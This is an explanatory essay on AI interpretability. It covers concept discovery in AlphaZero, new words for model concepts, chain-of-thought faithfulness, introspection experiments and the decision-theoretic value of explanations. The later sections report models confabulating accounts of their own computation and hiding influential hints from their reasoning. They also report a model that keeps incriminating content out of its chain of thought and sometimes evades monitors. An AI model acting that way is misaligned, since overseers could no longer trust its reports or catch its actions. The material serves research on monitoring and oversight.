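In this case people at least know that the system is sorting things into a category, which they might learn from examples. A system that designs its own maps could be harder to understand. It might gradually merge distances, dates and political relations into one arrangement, until nobody recognised the result as a map. A system that writes fluent English could also have alien content, because its sentence "Lucie is high risk" might not mean what it would mean if a person wrote it.

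Translation matches sentences that have the same content, so it can't work for alien content. Cappelen and Dever doubt that radical interpretation always produces some translation, as a follower of Davidson might reply. One reason is that an interpreter may find no human category that divides things as the system does. Radical interpretation also starts from a speaker's beliefs, desires or rational actions, and an AI system may have none of these.

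One alternative to translation is bridging, which pairs the alien content with human content that resembles or overlaps with it. For example, a description of a painting conveys part of what the painting shows but leaves out much of it. If no human content is similar enough, people can look for content that plays a corresponding role. "Ouch" and "I am in pain" correspond similarly, although "ouch" expresses pain without stating anything and "I am in pain" states that the speaker is in pain. A listener who treated one as the other would get something wrong but would still understand most of the situation.

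To find a content with a corresponding role, an interpreter has to know what the role is. Among people, contents help us explain actions and assess whether someone is reasoning well. If a system does nothing comparable to acting or weighing evidence, the interpreter has no role to match. Cappelen and Dever suggest looking for more general roles that both kinds of content could play, but they see no limit in principle to how far this search might have to go. A bridge can also fail unnoticed, just as the label "urgency" can fit most messages but not the stoical patient's.

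The other alternative is integration, in which people acquire the alien content. Suppose the data-mining system flashes a red light when it detects the factor, and people coin the word "gloobish". If the word means "has the feature that makes the light flash", anyone can use it immediately, but they learn nothing about the feature. Cappelen and Dever call this semantic deference. With metasemantic deference, "gloobish" would mean the feature itself, much as a patient can use a doctor's word for a disease without being able to define it. Cappelen and Dever are unsure whether people can defer to an AI system in this second way, because deferring to someone may involve thinking that they know more about the subject, and the system may not know anything.

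### Would capable models end up with human concepts anyway?

Concepts that models have and people lack would be a temporary problem if models came to share human concepts as they improved. In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis, which holds that the representations of capable networks converge on a shared model of the reality behind their data, whether the networks learn from pictures or text. If so, different networks should increasingly represent the same pairs of things as similar. The seven language models that Yuan and Søgaard trained on Othello fit this expectation, since they learned very similar features of the board.

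There is also evidence that models and people can develop some of the same concepts. AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, learned chess by playing against itself, without seeing any human games. Yet *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022) reports that probes could accurately predict many human chess concepts from the program's activations.

In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) expect the gap between human and machine concepts to widen again as machines surpass human performance, rather than close by itself as models get larger. They acknowledge that models and people seem to share more concepts than they used to. They also note that changing one meaningless word in a prompt can drastically change a model's response, for reasons people have not learned to understand.

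Superhuman performance is fairly weak evidence that a system has concepts people lack. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) note in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* that a system can also beat people through sheer computing power or through new ways of reasoning with familiar knowledge. But the probe results don't rule out such concepts, because a network that has many human concepts may have others as well. To find out, researchers have to look for concepts without starting from a list of human ones.

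### Extracting a concept from AlphaZero

AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search through possible moves and replies. The search ends with a preferred line of play and many rejected ones. Schut and colleagues looked for directions in the network's activations that could explain why AlphaZero preferred one line to another. For each candidate concept, they solved this problem:

make |v₁| + |v₂| + … as small as possible, such that v · z⁺(t) ≥ v · z⁻(t) at every step t

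Here v is the concept vector, and z⁺(t) and z⁻(t) are the activations after t moves of the preferred line and a rejected line, respectively. The concept should be more strongly present in the preferred line at every step. A vector of zeros also satisfies the condition as written, so the search has to exclude it. If the plan is meant to avoid something, the inequality is reversed.

Suppose each activation vector has two numbers. In the preferred line the activations are (2, 5) and then (3, 1), and in the rejected line they are (1, 5) and then (1, 2). The vector (1, 0) passes because it gives the preferred line a higher score at both steps, 2 against 1 and then 3 against 1. The vector (1, 1) also passes, with scores of 7 against 6 and then 4 against 3. The method prefers (1, 0) because its numbers add up to 1 instead of 2. In practice, Schut and colleagues compared the preferred line with several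 rejected ones to reduce noise.

The researchers chose layers in which AlphaZero's games might contain something that human games lack. In layer 19, activations spanned 7,857 independent directions for grandmasters' games and 8,269 for AlphaZero's, although the board positions were about equally varied. The 412 extra directions suggest that AlphaZero's games contain new concepts, though a direction may not correspond to a concept. To favour ideas that AlphaZero learned late, the researchers used positions where two versions of slightly different strength disagreed about the best move.

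### Filtering for teachable and new concepts

Many of the resulting vectors represented familiar ideas or applied to only one position. Schut and colleagues first tested whether another network could learn each concept. As the student, they used an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in less than 20 percent of the test positions for that concept. They trained it on positions that illustrated the concept and then tested it on new ones. For comparison, they also trained a student on random positions from AlphaZero's games.

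The students given positions that illustrated the concept improved much more. After 50 passes through a small set of positions, they reached a level that would otherwise have taken 10,000 to 250,000 training steps of self-play. They also improved more on random positions, so some of what they learned was probably not specific to the concept. This stage eliminated 97.6 percent of the candidates.

To test for novelty, the researchers tried to rebuild each concept vector from the main directions in human games and then from the same number of directions in AlphaZero's games. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's directions gave the better reconstruction for every number of directions they tried, which eliminated 27.1 percent of the remaining concepts. Passing this test is evidence that a concept is unusual in human games, but grandmasters might know an idea that they seldom get the chance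 to play.

One surviving concept led AlphaZero to move a bishop to g5, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn to h6. The bishop then retreated to e3, where a grandmaster had wanted to put it in the first place. The pawn's advance weakened Black's king, so this seemingly pointless detour allowed White to give up the queen for a long-term advantage. The sacrifice would have lost if the pawn had stayed where it was.

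Chess players are familiar with provoking a weakness, but not with doing so to prepare this kind of sacrifice. Schut and colleagues say they can't identify exactly what this position has in common with the others that illustrate the concept. They could only relate it to concepts that already have names, such as controlling space and recapturing pieces.

### Four grandmasters

Schut and colleagues then tried to teach 13 concepts to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. They chose such strong players because people at the limit of human knowledge seemed most likely to learn something just beyond it.

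Each player worked on a different set of three or four concepts. They first tried four puzzles per concept, then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred lines, and finally tried new puzzles for the same concepts. The researchers assigned puzzles to the first and last stages at random and never told the players which concept a puzzle illustrated. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

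| Grandmaster | Solved before teaching | Solved after teaching |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from solving 13 of 52 puzzles (25 percent) to solving 24 of 51 (47 percent). Their scores rose on eight concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. On the concept with the bishop detour, one grandmaster went from solving none of four puzzles to solving two of four.

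With so few puzzles, luck could account for much of the change. The first grandmaster contributed 5 of the 11 extra solutions, and the fourth gained only one. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, but by the usual formula, eight rises, three ties and two falls with that average have a standard error of at least 0.3. They call the result a proof of concept and say that a larger study is needed to draw statistical conclusions.

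Even a reliable improvement might have another cause. After seeing a dozen surprising solutions, a player may simply start to look for surprising moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but think such experienced players are less susceptible because they look for unobvious moves anyway. They could have tested this with a comparison group of grandmasters who studied other positions from AlphaZero's games for the same amount of time, as the comparison student did, but they describe no such group.

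Chess is a good place to start because people can test whether an unfamiliar idea works without understanding it. Ratings based on game results show that programs such as AlphaZero play better than any human, so a grandmaster has a good reason to take the bishop detour seriously before she sees the point. However, the study's scores measure agreement with AlphaZero, so a different but equally strong move would have counted as a mistake. A separate chess program could have judged the players' moves, and later games could show whether the lessons helped them win.

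### A new word for a model's concept

Schut and colleagues used puzzles to avoid describing the concepts, though they note that a truly novel concept may need a new term. Hewitt and colleagues, one of whom also worked on the AlphaZero study, argue that researchers should coin such terms deliberately. They argue that even a long description can't replace a term, because people would struggle to communicate if they had to describe a house every time they mentioned one, and they couldn't build words such as "houseboat" from the description.

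A new word also discourages people from assuming that a model's concept matches a human one. In 2017, OpenAI researchers found a "sentiment neuron" whose activity correlated with how positive or negative a text was. Hewitt and colleagues would give its concept a separate name, as a reminder that it probably differs from human sentiment in unknown ways.

They also propose a way to add such words to a language model. Researchers give the model one new token with its own vector, put the token in prompts, and pair each prompt with a preferred response and a rejected one. Training adjusts only the new vector to make the preferred responses more likely. The model behaves exactly as before when a prompt doesn't contain the new word.

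One trial used a new word to convey a human concept to a model. When Google's Gemma had to guess a number from 1 to 9, it guessed 5 and 7 so often that 100 guesses had only about a 20 percent chance of including the right number. Ten random guesses would have a 69 percent chance. Adding the new word, which meant "diverse", to the prompt made Gemma's guesses much more varied.

Another trial went in the opposite direction, from the model to people. Gemma scored its own responses out of five, and the researchers trained a word on the contrast between the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring responses. Gemma gave an average score of 3.8 to its responses when they asked for "extremely" good ones in this new sense, and 3.2 when they asked for "extremely not" good ones. One response to the "extremely not" good request was a refusal to give a recipe for tiramisu, which suggests that Gemma rates refusals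 poorly. However, the difference between the averages is small, and Gemma strongly tended to give everything a 4.

Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, tested the method on seven simple concepts, including flattery, wrong answers and single-sentence answers. They measured how much of the gap between Gemma's usual behaviour and the training examples each new word closed. For single-sentence answers, Gemma's usual answers averaged 42.9 sentences and the training examples averaged 1.2. The new word closed 98 percent of that gap, bringing the average answer to about two sentences. The seven words closed 92 percent of the gap on average, although the word for long answers closed only 36 percent.

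Gemma could also describe the new words in English, even though it had not been trained on descriptions of them. To check a description, the researchers put it in the prompt in place of the word. The longer descriptions closed 83 percent of the gap on average, but they were much less reliable for some concepts. For frequent use of the word "like", for example, the description closed 32 percent of the gap, while the new word closed slightly more than 100 percent.

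Gemma gave "lack" as one of its synonyms for the single-sentence word. Asking Gemma for a "lack answer" reduced its average from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, though an English speaker wouldn't expect such an answer to be short. The same request reduced the median answer of Gemini 2.5 Flash, another Google model, from 37 sentences to 4. Hewitt and colleagues call "lack" a machine-only synonym. The two models share a meaning for the word that people don't, though this may be because Google made both.

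A description can therefore control a model even if people learn nothing from it. The researchers also chose the seven concepts in advance, and all were already familiar. Their experiments show that a new word can control a model, but don't test whether a person can learn an unfamiliar concept from a model.

### Using a concept before anyone can define it

The clinic could try to teach the nurse its model's unnamed distinction through examples, as Schut and colleagues taught chess concepts to grandmasters. A researcher would collect messages from the first group and similar ones from the second. The nurse would study some of each, sort new ones herself and compare her answers with the model's. She might need more examples than a grandmaster would, or need to change a message and see whether the model moves it to the other group. A new word for the first group would help the staff discuss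 it, even if at first the word meant only "the messages the model puts there".

To check what she has learned, the clinic should test her on new messages and compare her with a colleague who practised for as long on random messages. If she agrees with the model more often than the colleague does, she has probably learned something about its distinction. The clinic would also have to check whether the new patients she picks out are more seriously ill than the others, using later diagnoses instead of the model's output. This is harder than checking a chess move, since diagnoses can take weeks and a patient may recover because she phoned him early. If her patients are no sicker than the others, she has no reason to phone them first, even if she has learned the model's distinction perfectly.

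## Does a model's own account of its reasoning match its computation?

Most people who use a language model never see its activations. If the nurse wants to know why the model marked a message as urgent, she will ask it or read the reasoning it wrote before answering. Either explanation will be in plain English and may well mention the heavy arm, but it is also output from the network she is trying to check.

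In 2025, researchers at Anthropic compared one such reply with the computation behind it. They asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the sum of 36 and 59 and used an attribution graph to trace how it reached 95. The graph showed two parallel paths. In the first, which estimated the sum, features for adding a number near 36 to one near 60 led to a feature for sums near 92. In the second, which found the last digit, a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 worked like an entry in a memorised table and activated a feature for sums ending in 5. Since 95 is the closest number to 92 that ends in 5, the two paths together determine the answer.

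When the researchers asked Haiku how it got 95, it replied that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1 and then added the tens. Schools teach this method, but the graph for the answer still showed the two parallel paths. The reply was a confabulation, a fluent explanation that makes false claims about what it explains.

The graph is also an interpretation, so the researchers tested part of it in another setting. The same last-digit feature was active when Haiku predicted the year in a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The volume numbers count up from 1959, so the year is 1959 + 36, or 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with one for two numbers that both end in 9, Haiku predicted 1998, as expected if the feature supplies the last digit.

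Haiku learned to explain addition from texts in which people explain it, but it learned to add through adjustments during training that made its predictions more accurate. Because it learned these skills separately, a model can be good at both adding and explaining addition without its explanations describing how it adds.

### Reasoning written before the answer

Haiku gave its explanation after the answer, so the explanation can't have helped produce the answer. A chain of thought, the text of intermediate reasoning that a model writes before its answer, can help because the model processes that text when it computes later tokens. Whether a chain of thought influenced the answer is a separate question from whether it left out something else that did.

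Anthropic researchers asked Haiku to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by 5, in a prompt where the user said they had worked it out by hand and got 4. Haiku can't calculate this cosine directly. It wrote that the cosine was 0.8, which gives 4 when multiplied by 5. According to the graph, it worked backwards from the user's 4 to find a cosine that would fit. When the researchers changed the user's answer, the chain of thought led to the new answer instead. On an easier problem that needed a square root, Haiku calculated the root correctly whatever the user suggested.

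The written 0.8 may well have helped Haiku reach 4. But the text presented 0.8 as the result of a calculation, and a reader would not have learned that it came from the user.

### Hints that change the answer

Researchers can look for omissions of this kind without examining the model's internal computation. At the clinic, the developer could run a message twice, adding the note "The receptionist thinks this is routine" the second time. If the model's answer changes from "Yes" to "No", the note probably caused the change, and he can check whether the chain of thought mentions the receptionist.

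Chen and colleagues ran a test like this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), using multiple-choice questions and six kinds of hint. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in only 25 percent of the cases where it had influenced the answer, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39 percent. Chains of thought that omitted the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so length did not indicate completeness. Models that had learned to exploit hints for reward through reinforcement learning disclosed this less than 2 percent of the time.

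Young repeated the experiment on 12 models whose weights are public, using 498 questions and hints that always pointed to a wrong answer. Models switched to the hinted answer in 10,276 cases. Claude Sonnet 4 judged that the chain of thought acknowledged relying on the hint in 69.7 percent of these cases, with rates ranging from 39.7 percent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The number of parameters a model used for each token explained almost none of the variation.

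A second procedure, which searched for keywords and sent unclear cases to three other language models, gave different results:

| Hint | Cases | Disclosed, by Claude's judgement | Disclosed, by the second procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| The question's metadata contains this answer | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
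| The automatic grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone got this answer from the key without permission | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The gap is widest for the professor hint. A model might mention the professor's opinion in its chain of thought, say it will work the problem out independently, and then give the professor's answer. A keyword search counts this as disclosure, but a judge checking whether the model acknowledges relying on the hint may not. The definition of disclosure therefore affects the result about as much as the choice of model does. It may help explain why DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8 percent in Young's study and 39 percent in the earlier one, though Young also used more explicit hints and possibly a newer version of the model.

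Some of the undisclosed cases may not be omissions. A model's answer can change just because the prompt is longer, and if it changes to the hinted option by chance, the model has no influence from the hint to disclose. These chance matches would lower the disclosure rate most for the weakest hints, such as the one about an earlier conversation, which changed far fewer answers than the others in the table.

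Many products show only the final reply, so the nurse may never see the chain of thought. In a rougher keyword count, Young found mentions of the hint in about 87.5 percent of the chains of thought and 28.6 percent of the final replies. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93 percent and zero. An auditor who can read the reasoning could find out about the receptionist's note in cases where a nurse reading only the reply would not.

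### Decisions that come before the text

An omission is easier to understand if the model had settled on its answer before it wrote any reasoning. *Therefore I am. I Think* (Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues, 2026) studied models deciding whether to call a tool, such as a search engine. A linear probe could predict the decision with high confidence from activations recorded before the reasoning began. Steering the activations along the direction for the decision reversed the decision in 7 to 79 percent of examples, depending on the model and the test. After a reversal, the chain of thought often contained reasons for the new decision rather than objections to it.

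The steering result is evidence that the direction affects the decision, although, as is usual with steering, the steered activations may be unlike normal ones. The probe result is weaker evidence. A doctor who glances at a message can often predict what she will conclude after reading it properly, but she might still change her mind.

*Reasoning Theater* (2026) compared how early a model's final answer becomes available in its activations and in its text. The researchers trained probes to read the answer from the activations, and also interrupted the model partway through its reasoning and made it answer immediately. A separate model read the chain of thought and reported when the text first indicated an answer. On MMLU, a set of exam questions in many subjects, the probes and interrupted answers were often correct from the start, long before the text indicated an answer. On GPQA-Diamond,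 a set of graduate-level science questions, the answer became available gradually in both the activations and the text. For DeepSeek-R1, the researchers' measure of how far the activations were ahead of the text was 0.417 on MMLU and only 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond.

Activations can also reveal the influence of a hint. *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026) cites a study by Mirtaheri and Belkin in which probes predicted, before a model had written anything, whether it would use a hint. These probes did as well as a language model that read the entire chain of thought. Probes applied after the reasoning did better than the language model, so the activations contained evidence that it had not found in the text.

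### When the model needs the text

The difference between MMLU and GPQA-Diamond fits an argument for trusting chains of thought on difficult problems. Each layer of a transformer can affect only later layers, so the clinic's 28-layer model can carry out only a limited number of steps in sequence internally. A result near the top of the network can get back to the bottom only if the model writes a token, which then enters at the first layer. A calculation in which each step depends on the one before therefore has to pass through the text if it needs more steps than the layers allow.

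Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) of Google DeepMind made this argument precise in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*. They define opaque serial depth as the length of the longest computation a system can do without interpretable intermediate steps such as a chain of thought. They calculated upper limits on this depth for Google's Gemma 3 models and released a program that calculates them for other networks. A low limit means that a model can do little long reasoning without interpretable steps.

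*Ceiling of a Task* (2026) proves results about replacing the chain of thought with filler. The test problems resemble working out the final order of cups after a long series of swaps, where each step depends on the last. Small transformers solved them perfectly at every length when they could write out their steps, but did no better than chance when the researchers erased those steps. Larger reasoning models also lost their advantage without the text.

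Theorems of this kind don't always apply to ordinary use. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) discusses a related limit that takes effect only for texts far longer than any real model could process. The researchers still expect a shortage of sequential steps to cause real failures, but they treat the theorem as motivation for that expectation, not as a prediction of the failures.

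*From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) tested how a model's written reasoning affects its answer by altering the reasoning and letting the model continue. Models ignored the damaged reasoning on easy questions and still gave the right answer, but on hard questions they followed the written steps even when these were wrong. Across 28,584 continuations, the difficulty of the question accounted for 98.8 percent of the variation that the analysis could explain, while the type of damage accounted for 0.8 percent. Difficulty is relative to the model, so damaged reasoning on the same question can mislead a weaker model but leave a stronger model's answer unchanged.

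In the hint experiments, a hint that supplies the answer makes a hard question easy, so the model no longer needs to reason in writing. Low disclosure rates there don't show that a model's text would be equally uninformative about a long calculation. At the clinic, the model can probably answer "Is this message urgent?" without writing anything first, and any reasoning it writes may have little effect. It would be more likely to depend on its written steps if it had to adjust a drug dose for a patient's weight, age, kidney function and other medicines.

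Even when a model needs to write out its reasoning to complete a task, a reader may misinterpret the text. The proofs in *Ceiling of a Task* don't require the chain of thought to be faithful or readable, so a model could keep track of the cups in a private notation. The text can also include every step of a calculation but omit why the model started it. In the dosing example, the auditor could check each multiplication and still not know that a remark by the patient had made the model choose the wrong drug.

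Wang, He and colleagues (2026) directly compare a model's written reasoning with its internal computation in *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*. As the model writes each token of its reasoning, their method uses a projection like the Jacobian lens to put the contents of successive layers into words. A classifier then uses how concepts appear, move between layers and reach the output to detect unfaithful reasoning and locate where it begins. They report that the method also works on other datasets and types of model. However, the classifier's accuracy is limited by the labels it learned from, and the two columns of disclosure rates show how much such labels can differ.

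### Less readable reasoning in 2026

An overseer doesn't always need a complete account of a model's reasoning. If she only wants to know whether the model is about to delete a patient's file, the chain of thought is useful as long as it reveals that. Researchers call this weaker property monitorability. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, Gizmodo recalled that several OpenAI researchers had co-written a 2025 paper that called chain-of-thought monitoring valuable but "fragile".

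OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for that release states that Astra is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information there. In tests that pushed it to avoid detection, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI adds that the evidence comes largely from such tests and that Astra breaks safety and security restrictions less often than Sol. OpenAI also found no sign of reasoning hidden inside unrelated text, which suggests that any evasion may be limited to tasks that need little reasoning. That would fit the argument from serial depth. Even so, OpenAI concludes that auditors need methods beyond reading the chain of thought.

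Changes in model design could weaken the argument from serial depth. Fortune (2026) reports that Astra uses a looped transformer, which sends activations through the same layers more than once. If the clinic's model ran its 28 layers four times for each token, it could take as many sequential steps as a 112-layer network before it wrote a word. The safety experts in Fortune's report feared that other companies would copy the technique and take it further, until models no longer had to write down any of their reasoning. They did not claim that the loops necessarily make Astra harder to monitor.

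### Can a model detect its own states?

If the written reasoning becomes less informative, an overseer might ask the model directly about its internal states. But she can't assume the reply is accurate, as Haiku's answer about addition shows. To test such replies, a researcher needs to know what state the model is in, and one way to know is to induce that state.

Lindsey (2025), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, used a method called concept injection. To get a vector for "bread", for example, Lindsey recorded a model's activation just before it answered "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average activation for other words. He then told the model that he might inject a thought into its activations, added the vector in some trials, and asked whether the model detected a thought and what the thought was about.

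Claude Opus 4.1 detected the injection and named the concept in about 20 percent of trials, at the best injection strength and at a layer about two-thirds through the network. When Lindsey injected nothing, the released models never reported detecting a thought in 100 trials, though this result is compatible with a true false-positive rate of up to about 3 percent. Under these conditions, a reported detection was therefore good evidence of an injection. Because the model missed most injections, a denial was only weak evidence that there had been none.

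Lindsey tested whether an injected vector simply makes a model more likely to answer "yes". Injecting the same vectors during unrelated questions to which the model normally answers "no" did not increase the number of "yes" answers. The vector might also make the model so inclined to talk about bread that it claims a detection just to mention it. In another version, the model could name a concept of its choice if it detected nothing, so it could mention bread without claiming a detection. The model still succeeded in 18 percent of 50 trials.

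These controls relate to Lindsey's four conditions for introspection. The model's report of its state must be accurate, and it must depend on that state. A model that calls itself a transformer because it learned to from its training data meets the first condition but not the second. The model must also not infer its state from its own earlier output, as someone might realise they are angry from hearing themselves shout. It must also register internally that it is in the state, and a tendency to say the word "bread" is not enough. Lindsey did not test this last condition directly, but the experiment gives indirect evidence for it because the model has to judge that something is unusual before it names the concept.

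Another experiment produced both introspection and confabulation. Lindsey showed a model a sentence unrelated to bread, asked which word came to mind and forced the reply "bread". When he asked whether it had meant to say that, the model usually called it an accident. If he injected the vector for "bread" into the activations before the forced reply, the model often accepted the word as intentional and made up a reason for it. Its claim about what it had intended therefore depended partly on its earlier activations.

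Later work supports the finding that models can detect an anomaly more than the finding that they can name it. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues) reports moderate detection rates and no false positives across a variety of prompts. Detection was strongest when the model answered in the assistant role shaped by its later training. Mahowald (2026) replicated the experiment in large open models and found that they could detect an anomaly without reliably identifying it. Their wrong guesses were often common, concrete words such as "apple", and these came sooner than correct guesses. The models seem to have a general signal that responds to many kinds of disturbance, and they then guess at the cause.

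A warning that detects anomalies in the model's internal state would be of limited use to the nurse, because that state may be normal for the model when it misjudges a stoical patient. Lindsey also warns that results from injected vectors may not carry over to more natural situations.

### Training a model to explain itself

Training a model on examples with known answers might help it describe its computation better. Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, used existing interpretability methods to produce these answers. They trained models to describe what activates a given direction, to predict the effect of patching an activation, and to predict how removing a hint from the prompt would change an answer.

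They also tested the privileged access hypothesis, which Barez and colleagues count among the field's core hypotheses. It holds that a model trained to explain its own internal computations can do so more accurately than another model trained for the same job. For the first task, Li and colleagues trained several models to explain Llama 3.1 8B. A language model scored their descriptions of unfamiliar sparse autoencoder features by how closely they matched the existing labels. For whole activations, which have no labels, another model predicted from each description where the activation's direction would be strong, and the score was the correlation with the real values. Both scores are out of 100:

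| Model trained to explain Llama 3.1 8B | Features | Whole activations |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B itself | 76.2 | 49.7 |
| Llama 3 8B, an earlier version | 77.0 | 49.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a fine-tuned version | 77.1 | 46.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, a much larger relative | 74.1 | 33.8 |
| Qwen3 8B, an unrelated model | 70.3 | 21.1 |

Llama 3.1 8B explained itself better than a Llama model almost nine times its size did, especially on whole activations. But closely related models did about as well, so the advantage doesn't depend on being the same model. The larger Llama and Qwen had to learn a conversion from Llama 3.1 8B's activations to their own. The larger Llama scored 33.8 on whole activations when its conversion started from a version trained in advance, but only 12.6 when it started from random numbers. Li and colleagues conclude that having similar activations helps one model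 explain another. Lindsey describes a related finding by Song and colleagues, who saw no advantage for a model predicting its own outputs beyond what they would expect from similarity between models.

Privileged access in this sense resembles familiarity with an encoding more than introspection. A model can interpret its own activations because it already uses the same encoding, and so can a closely related model. Also, the explainer in these experiments was a copy that had been trained further, while the model it explained stayed fixed.

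The results for hints are the most relevant to the nurse. Li and colleagues gave Qwen3 8B multiple-choice questions that ended with a hint such as "Hint: A". They chose the questions so that removing the hint changed the model's answer about half the time. Before training, Qwen predicted a change in 8.6 percent of cases, and its full prediction, including the new answer, was right 8.9 percent of the time. After training, its full prediction was right 83.4 percent of the time, compared with 58.1 percent for a Llama model trained on the same task. Whether a model reports a hint therefore depends partly on what it has learned to say. But these hints all had the same simple form, and a receptionist's opinion in the middle of a message might be harder to recognise.

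The explainer will also learn to repeat any mistakes in its training answers, such as a wrong sparse autoencoder label. Li and colleagues recommend checking its explanations against more rigorous methods when the stakes are high. This is easy for questions about the input. The developer could ask the trained model which phrases in a message affected its answer, then delete each phrase in turn and rerun the message to see whether the answer changes.

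## Does knowing what a model represents let people act on it?

Suppose the developer has confirmed that the phrase "can this wait" lowers the clinic model's urgency score. He could delete the phrase from incoming messages, add training examples that contain it, or steer the model's activations. Each of these might fix the error, do nothing, or cause new errors. Knowing the cause helps him only if it leads him to a fix that works better than what he would have done anyway.

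Orgad and colleagues call interpretability research actionable if it guides decisions about something other than interpretability, and they rate it on two scales. Concreteness is how precisely the research specifies an action, from a vague remark that a finding might help with safety to complete instructions. Validation is how much evidence there is that the action achieves something useful. The developer's finding would score highly on both if he published the training examples he added and showed that the retrained model missed fewer emergencies.

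Orgad and colleagues also want interpretability researchers to compare their methods with ordinary ones. They cite AxBench, a benchmark on which prompting and fine-tuning often steered language models better than interpretability methods did.

The two scales don't specify how much evidence is enough. Orgad and colleagues place the study that taught AlphaZero's chess concepts to grandmasters at the high end of both, although it had only four players and described no comparison group.

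### How much is a reading worth?

Hullman argues in *Interpretability research already has a framework for actionability. It's called decision theory* that decision theory, the mathematical study of choice under uncertainty, already has an exact measure of how useful information is. To use it, a researcher must specify the possible states of the world, the available actions, a score for each action in each state, and the signal, which is the information the decision-maker receives. The researcher also needs data on how often each signal occurs in each state.

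In Hullman's example, an auditor must decide whether a model's training data contained toxic comments. The auditor sees a prompt, the model's continuation and a list of active sparse autoencoder features, then chooses whether to flag the model. A correct decision scores 1.

Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, define the value of a signal as the best expected score with it minus the best expected score without it:

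value = E_v[max_a E(u(a, s) | v)] − max_a E(u(a, s))

Here u(a, s) is the score for action a in state s, v is the signal, and E is a probability-weighted average. In the first term, the decision-maker chooses the best action for each signal she might receive. In the second, she has to choose the same action for every case.

Suppose an auditor must pass or reject 100 models, 20 of which are faulty. If she can't tell which ones are faulty, her most accurate choice is to pass them all, which is right for 80 percent of them. A reading of the models' internals then flags 16 of the 20 faulty models and 8 of the 80 sound ones. If she rejects the flagged models and passes the rest, she is right about 16 faulty models and 72 sound ones, which raises her accuracy from 80 to 88 percent.

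Accuracy treats both kinds of mistake as equally bad, but passing a faulty medical model may be much worse than rejecting a sound one. Suppose rejecting a sound model costs 1 unit, and the cost of passing a faulty one varies:

| Cost of passing one faulty model | Lowest total cost without the reading | Lowest total cost with the reading | Value of the reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 12 | 8 |
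| 4 | 80 | 24 | 56 |
| 10 | 80 | 48 | 32 |
| 20 | 80 | 80 | 0 |

The reading is equally accurate in every row, but its value rises and then falls to zero. In the last row, the 76 models without a flag still include four faulty ones. Passing all 76 would mean a loss of 80 units and rejecting them a loss of 72, so the auditor should reject every model, flagged or not.

Hullman complains that researchers in many user studies give participants one scoring rule, or none, and then judge them by another. If researchers told auditors that a miss was 20 times as bad as a false alarm, sensible auditors would reject every model in this example. A researcher who then scored them on accuracy would find them right 20 percent of the time and might wrongly blame the reading for the low score.

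### What an explanation adds for an ideal reasoner

Guo and colleagues prove that some explanations have no value for an ideal decision-maker, who knows all the relevant probabilities and can do any calculation instantly. If an explanation is a function of the model's input and output, and she already has both, she can work it out herself, so receiving it can't improve her decisions.

People are different because they can't do every calculation. Anyone who knows the number 8,633 has enough information to find its factors, but most people would still learn something from being told that the factors are 89 and 97. Similarly, a tired nurse might overlook the mention of a heavy arm in a long message, and an explanation that points it out could help her even though she has the message. Guo and colleagues conclude that anyone who expects such explanations to help people assumes that people don't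 fully use the information they have.

Explanations often don't help people in practice. Guo and colleagues cite a review of 370 studies of people making decisions with AI, in which explanations did not significantly improve the decisions. To find out why, they recommend measuring how much an ideal agent could gain from the case information, how much of that gain people already achieve with their own judgement, and how much people improve when they receive the explanation.

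Suppose an ideal agent at the clinic would choose the right patient to phone first 90 percent of the time, and the nurse already does so 85 percent of the time. An explanation can then add at most 5 percentage points, so a trial in which it added 1 point would be less disappointing than it looked. The researcher might do better to choose a harder task.

Guo and colleagues illustrate the first step with hospital records and chest X-rays. A doctor decides whether to do a biopsy and scores 1 if the biopsy finds disease, 0 if it doesn't, and 0.5 for not doing one. Making the best use of the patients' data raised the expected score by about 0.12, roughly a quarter of the best score possible without the data. They also tested four kinds of explanation on their own. Two showed similar patients, and two rated how much each part of the input mattered. The similar patients carried more information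 about the disease than the ratings, but all four kinds carried far less than the full data.

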